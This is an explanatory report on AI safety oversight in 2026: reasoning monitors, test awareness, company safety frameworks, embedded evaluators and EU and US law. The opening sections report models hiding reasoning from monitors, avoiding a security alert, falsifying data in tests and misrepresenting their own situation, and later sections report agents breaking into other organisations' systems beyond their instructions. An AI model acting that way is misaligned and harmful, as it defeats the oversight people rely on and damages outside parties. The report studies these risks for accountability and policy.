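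Tests of outputs can miss a model that gives an acceptable answer for a bad reason or hides what it is doing, and these methods address that hazard. When a model does badly on a test, its answer alone may not show whether it tried. Inspection succeeds if it catches concealed misconduct without raising too many false alarms over honest mistakes.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its newest model, Astra, on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what it writes. To test how well models control their reasoning, OpenAI gave them a problem and an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and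 the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, as instructed, and still answered a history question correctly.

The system card traces most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra can do more without writing anything down, so it often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When its reasoning is longer, most of the difference from Sol disappears, except in two of the test settings.

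OpenAI cautions that most of these results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A monitor designed for the particular test missed almost no sabotage when it could also see Astra's actions. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that pages the security team.

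OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it committed fewer violations than Sol in behaviour tests. This result is less reassuring than it appears, because written reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a model behaves well in a test for the right reasons. If the reasoning becomes less informative, good behaviour in tests becomes harder to interpret.

Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts were more worried that competitors would take Astra's "looped" design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. The design reuses parts of the network, so the model can do more calculation without written steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over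 its reasoning, but even if that is correct, it does not address the worry about later models.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead. When Anthropic first disclosed its models' break-ins, it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, as their written reasoning repeatedly stated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and had discounted strong evidence that the targets were real. It then tested new monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors caught two but missed the most serious because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

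Looking inside the network could in principle avoid this problem, but the results so far are modest. Anthropic says its examination of the models' internal state only "weakly" suggested a mismatch with what the models had written. In AISI's work on sandbagging, probes performed well on small models, even on hard tasks where monitors that read only the text became less accurate. On a larger model doing a more complex task, both methods lost accuracy. Models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and these are difficult to tell from deliberate ones.

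### From a good test score to safe use

A good test score is evidence of safe use only if the model behaves the same way in testing and in use and the test includes whatever causes harm in practice, but both conditions are doubtful.

Models may recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training models to reason about rules against covert action before acting. The training was designed to stop models from secretly pursuing their own aims. Covert actions became much rarer in tests, but the models also mentioned more often that someone might be testing them. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected a test. More recently, OpenAI saw a related trend while training Astra, whose reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored increased slightly, by an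 amount that varied with the training data.

Apollo examined a nearly finished version of Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Because of these mentions and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

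Those percentages count only the suspicions that the model wrote down, so the true rate could be higher. Suspicion can also raise or lower a score, since the model may behave better than usual or take risks because it assumes that nothing is real. The newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulation took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic could not tell what they would have done on a real network.

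Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed an AI agent in an isolated test environment and tried to keep it from knowing where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so a high score may not indicate high capability.

The second condition fails when a test leaves out the tools, the users or the workload. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, compared with 60.5 for Sol. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because longer answers tend to earn more points. Neither score measures what happens when a tired doctor has 40 draft orders to approve and one patient's record is missing a weight.

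Testing a model without the system around it can also make it look worse than it will be in use. OpenAI ran many of its behaviour tests without the filters and monitors that protect customers, and the office tests show how much one set of instructions can change the results. The score for a bare model is therefore a poor estimate of a hospital's risk and may be too high or too low. This is one reason some safety engineers deny that safety is a property of a model.

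Developers may reply that they can make tests more realistic and repeat them for every new model. OpenAI went furthest, with a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to its last step and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final step, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4, with level 3 covering actions such as deleting stored data without asking.

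Astra received 34 serious flags (level 3 or above), or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135%. The tasks were also fairly convincing. When a judge model compared an original record with Astra's version, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time; random guessing would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, far below the rates in Apollo's tests, although Sol's rate was only 2.8%. Excluding every task in which either model showed such awareness made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

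This is better evidence than invented puzzles, and it partly answers the objection about test awareness. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra tends to write down less that would incriminate it, so flags could have fallen partly because the monitor missed misconduct. OpenAI also warns that work inside the company differs from customers' work, and treats the result mainly as evidence about the risk from its own internal use.

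A hospital could supply realistic medical cases for a similar simulation, and a developer could repeat it with each new version of the model to see whether that version drafts fewer wrong doses. But the simulation ends with the model's next step, so it would not show whether the doctor notices the wrong doses that remain.

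## Do developers keep to their own safety policies?

A safety test protects people only if the company acts on the result. Several AI companies have published policies on what they will do if a model has a dangerous ability. They have kept some of these promises and dropped or reinterpreted others. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has complied, because the policies are loosely worded and each company judges its own compliance.

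### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework names dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, the protections a company must have in place if a model has them, and the person or board who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model would make an existing danger much worse, and OpenAI must have protections in place before releasing it. A Critical model would create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must also have protections in place during development, because the model could do harm before any customer uses it.

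Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the scores with levels they chose in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or outside testing. If the group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a second report on the ways severe harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it and how well they work. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process.

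OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a prescribing assistant gave one child ten times the right dose, the harm would be far below that threshold, so a hospital would have to rely on its own checks and OpenAI's other policies.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not quantify that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's 2025 version, called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for protections against misuse.

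### The first Critical model

OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks for known software flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer once a well-protected browser opened a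 file.

OpenAI then released Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The ordinary version had stronger refusals and a monitor that could halt unauthorised actions. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI had warned these safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work. People using ChatGPT might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through another company's software would stop. If the hospital's assistant ran on Astra, its staff would need a plan for these interruptions.

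It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. For a Critical model, the 2025 text required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, 11 days after the first warning, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had paused some training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

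The text doesn't settle whether OpenAI complied. If those controls amounted to the missing standard, it did. If OpenAI had to define the standard in the framework first, it arguably should have stopped all development of Astra. OpenAI could also argue that the rule applied only from 1 September, when it confirmed the classification.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released it without the required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety work. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The framework's required safeguards include protections against a misaligned model when the company uses a High cyber model widely in-house. But the risk description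 beside them refers to models that can also work for long periods without human direction, which gives OpenAI some support for a narrower reading.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put these protections in place. The Midas Project argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend not to keep promises that conflict with releasing a model. The Codex case fits that claim better than the Astra case, in which OpenAI delayed both development and release.

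### Scores for promises and for documents

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric and public evidence to score how well AI companies had kept the promises they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six companies that scored at least 60% were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

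These scores partly measure openness. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments or report progress publicly, so a company that kept its commitments without publicising it could score as badly as one that did nothing. Many commitments were also so vague that the researchers could not be sure what would fulfil them.

The promises made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to check, because one of them was to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Companies could largely decide for themselves what the framework contained. Only four companies had one when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared in September 2024. The number had grown substantially by the following year, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still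 had none, although the deadline had passed.

The safety policies vary in quality. Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of them for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. The 65 weighted criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

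The criteria may be too strict for a new field, because they come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Schaffelder and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural, but they also calculate that a company could reach 54% just by adopting the best practices its competitors already use. The age of the field therefore explains only part of the gap.

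There is also no agreed standard for assessing developers. An earlier review of company statements used 42 safety practices, and another researcher proposed nine criteria for frameworks. A different list or different weights could change the ranking.

A more basic limitation is that SaferAI graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Schaffelder and colleagues found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic had the highest score in December 2025 but removed its best-known commitment two months later.

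### Anthropic drops a pledge, OpenAI holds back a model

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set required protections for each level of capability. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

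Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the fixed trigger with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

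The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Anthropic announced the change to its policy openly and called the policy voluntary. But it had also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the company's own thresholds. It is hard to see how a company could honour that promise without being willing to pause.

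On 28 September, by contrast, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the model it had classified as Critical. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes the trade-off between getting a model to keep working when it meets an obstacle and keeping it within what the user has allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described it as a model the company was holding back.

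Anthropic removed a written rule that would have forced it to pause, while OpenAI withheld a model under a process that left the decision to its leadership. This is some evidence that a company can show restraint without a rule that requires it, but weaker evidence that OpenAI will do so regularly. OpenAI announced the decision a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, and days after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, as NPR reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Public pressure may therefore have mattered as much as the test results.

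### Outside checks by invitation

Each company in these cases judged its own work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would see how a company trains and monitors its models, whereas most outside testers see only a model shortly before release.

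According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

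By mid-October Anthropic had given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff. Under the terms described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but can require it to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

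Anthropic compares METR's presence at the company to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an authority with legal power over the bank, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, so its work should last until about March 2027. It will study, among other things, whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was secretly working against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice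 of groups but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

Employees are another possible check. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation through an internal channel, and the company promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, CNBC reported in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, a reporting channel works only if employees trust it, and the dismissals may have made them more cautious.

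Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September, which extended some of these checks to more companies. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord has no legal force and names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates for carrying it out that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December.

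| Promise in the accord | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee to oversee the controls | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

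These dates were all in the future when the companies agreed to them, so by early December the accord had produced only a timetable. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further by giving evaluators access.

### Competition against access and speed

Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge is also the main argument against relying on companies' own limits. A company that pauses alone puts itself at a disadvantage because its competitors can catch up, and if they are less careful, the public may be no safer. OpenAI's framework accounts for this problem by letting the company lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions should slow a race to lower standards, but OpenAI decides whether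 it has met them.

The events of 2026 show that competition does not always stop developers from slowing down for safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from new security measures, and estimated that monitoring models added about 20% to the computing needed to run them. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, even after Anthropic had said in mid-August that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. However, OpenAI slowed down only after its own agents had broken into another company, when carrying on as before would also have harmed OpenAI.

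Defenders of company-run safety can reply that no outsider could act as quickly. A regulator that learns of a problem from a written report would be days or weeks behind the company. OpenAI's monitors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November OpenAI could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's new procedures.

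This is a good reason for a company's own staff to operate the monitors and the off switch, but a much weaker one for letting the company decide alone when to relax the rules. Changing a threshold or dropping a pledge takes weeks of discussion, so an outside body would have time to examine the change and object. A legislature can require such a review or make a company follow its published framework. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2026, METR can publicly criticise a change at Anthropic but cannot stop it.

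## What do laws and codes of practice require, and have they changed anything?

Some of the safety work that developers used to do by choice is now a legal duty. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on how developers of the most capable models must handle severe risks. Other laws put duties on organisations that use AI, such as employers that use it to screen job applicants. So far these laws have produced documents and, in Europe, formal questions from a regulator. There is little evidence that the laws have changed how companies build or use AI, and none of it measures a reduction in harm.

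### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the company that provides a model, the organisation that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system.

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, share information with authorities and with those who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce any large-scale risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The large-scale risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting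 AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Under the EU AI Act, a provider's duties depend on what its system is for. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, credit, education and policing. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, can also be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data used to build it, make it keep logs, write instructions and design it so that a person can oversee it. Before the system reaches the market, the provider must also show that it meets these requirements, but for most uses outside regulated products the provider does the assessment itself.

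Under the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Some deployers, including public bodies and lenders, must also assess in advance how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template for that assessment in November 2026.

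If the hospital's prescribing assistant counted as a high-risk medical device, the AI company would have to tell the hospital what the model can and cannot do. The hospital, as the assistant's provider, would have to look for hazards such as a missing body weight and design against them. It would also have to train the doctors who approve the orders, because it is the assistant's deployer too. The hospital's duties are the ones that could prevent a tenfold overdose for one child, since the AI company's extra duties concern harm on a far larger scale.

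The hospital and the AI company would also answer to different authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a model's provider builds on them. National authorities supervise most other systems and deployers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirmed this split and extended the AI Office's supervision to systems built by another company in the provider's corporate group.

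### The postponed duties

The July amendment also changed the timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on identifying chatbots and labelling deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
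| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Legislators added the December 2026 bans and postponed the last two dates, originally August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns businesses not to mistake this for a general pause, and the dates for model providers' duties did not change. But the postponed rules include most of the Act's requirements for organisations that use AI.

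A high-risk system already in use before its compliance date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, so some systems may never have to. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that introduced its assistant in 2027 could therefore keep using it indefinitely without complying, as long as the design didn't change significantly.

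The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and companies need to know which tests or records will satisfy them. A *harmonised standard* specifies these, and authorities presume that a company following one complies with the part of the law it covers.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on how providers should manage quality, appeared only in October 2026, when the rest were still in preparation. The new dates for the duties are fixed, so the duties could still take effect before the remaining standards are ready.

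The amendment also weakened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it. Now they only have to take measures to "support the development" of that understanding. The legislators said the original duty burdened smaller companies and did not suit every kind of provider and deployer. Staff training is one of the few controls that act directly on the operator, and authorities will now find it harder to show that an employer has done too little.

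### A code for the largest models

Model providers have more detailed guidance than deployers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and sets out a procedure for meeting the EU AI Act's short list of duties.

A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework for managing severe risks and sends it to the AI Office. For each model, it identifies the ways the model could cause large-scale harm, always including the four kinds the Commission lists. It then tests the model and compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add protections or hold the model back. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the tests, the protections and its reasons for considering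 the risk acceptable. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, and it continues to monitor the model after release.

This procedure closely resembles the companies' own frontier safety frameworks and shares one of their weaknesses, since each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk. Here, however, a public authority receives each company's reasoning and can challenge it.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still comply with the AI Act but has to show its compliance another way. Signing does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard, and as of October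 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties on AI providers rest on the providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they proposed that the EU build the capacity to verify such claims, including how much computing a company used and how its models scored in tests.

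### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission can demand information, examine a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance and uses these powers when talks are not enough.

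The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining investigatory powers under the EU AI Act. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor taken part in informal talks.

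In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report.

The AI Office followed up on 6 November with questions about the break-ins themselves. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. The questions covered how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, what the companies had changed in response, and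 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that by mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty. In late November the Commission was still gathering information. Four months is a short time for such an investigation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which grades companies' safety frameworks, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

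There is also a dispute over whether the Act covers the break-ins at all. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that it does not cover a model that escapes during a company's internal test. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, agreed that the rules do not cover the test itself but said they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that view, the Commission could act against a model still in testing only after its containment had failed. A court may eventually have to decide.

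Limited staff and American opposition could also slow enforcement. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic might provoke a similar response.

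The AI Office has sources of information besides the developers. It has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for organisations that build systems on general-purpose models. Such an organisation can complain if it believes a model provider has broken the Act, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the AI company withheld information that the hospital needed to use the model safely, the hospital could report the company directly to the AI Office.

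### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

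SB 53 lets the state's attorney general sue a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a dispute like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex can now go to court. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, and still comply.

Two other American laws cover the organisations that use AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was designed to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and health care. In August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, which left time to rewrite it. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens candidates for jobs and promotions.

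| Law | Whom it binds | What it acts on | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced models | Model providers | Testing, protection and documentation of models | The provider, outside evaluators under the code, and the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | System providers and deployers | Design and use of systems | Often the provider itself; national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
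| California SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | Published frameworks and conduct under them | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the most capable models | Published frameworks and conduct under them | Office in the state's financial regulator; attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
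| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Developers and deployers | Discrimination in important decisions | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Use of hiring software | An independent auditor; the city's consumer and worker protection department | $1,500 per violation |

All six are system-level controls, but most of the rules aimed at the most capable AI place requirements on developers, who also supply much of the information used to check whether they comply. The EU postponed its main rules for organisations that use AI but kept the dates for model providers.

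Starting with developers is practical because a regulator can question ten companies much more easily than thousands of hospitals and employers, and correcting a fault in a model corrects it for everyone who uses the model. But rules for developers cannot prevent errors made by the organizations using the model, such as a hospital recording a child's weight incorrectly.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

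New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest public record of these laws. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group:

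selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices about screening tools from 13 (about 3%).

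These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside interviews can conclude that it needs no audit. It does not have to publish that conclusion, so an outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

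The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools treat groups similarly, or because employers with worse results stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply to them.

The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Operators at the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the wrong place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

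Rejected applicants usually can't tell that a program rejected them, so a shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied. An inspector with power to see an employer's software and records could determine whether the law covers a tool and whether the tool treats groups differently. The law would work better if employers also had to declare why they considered a tool exempt.

### Documents, practice and harm

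A law of this kind can have three effects: companies publish documents, they change what they do, and fewer people come to harm. The later effects depend partly on the earlier ones, but a company can publish an audit without changing anything, and a change in practice may not make anyone safer.

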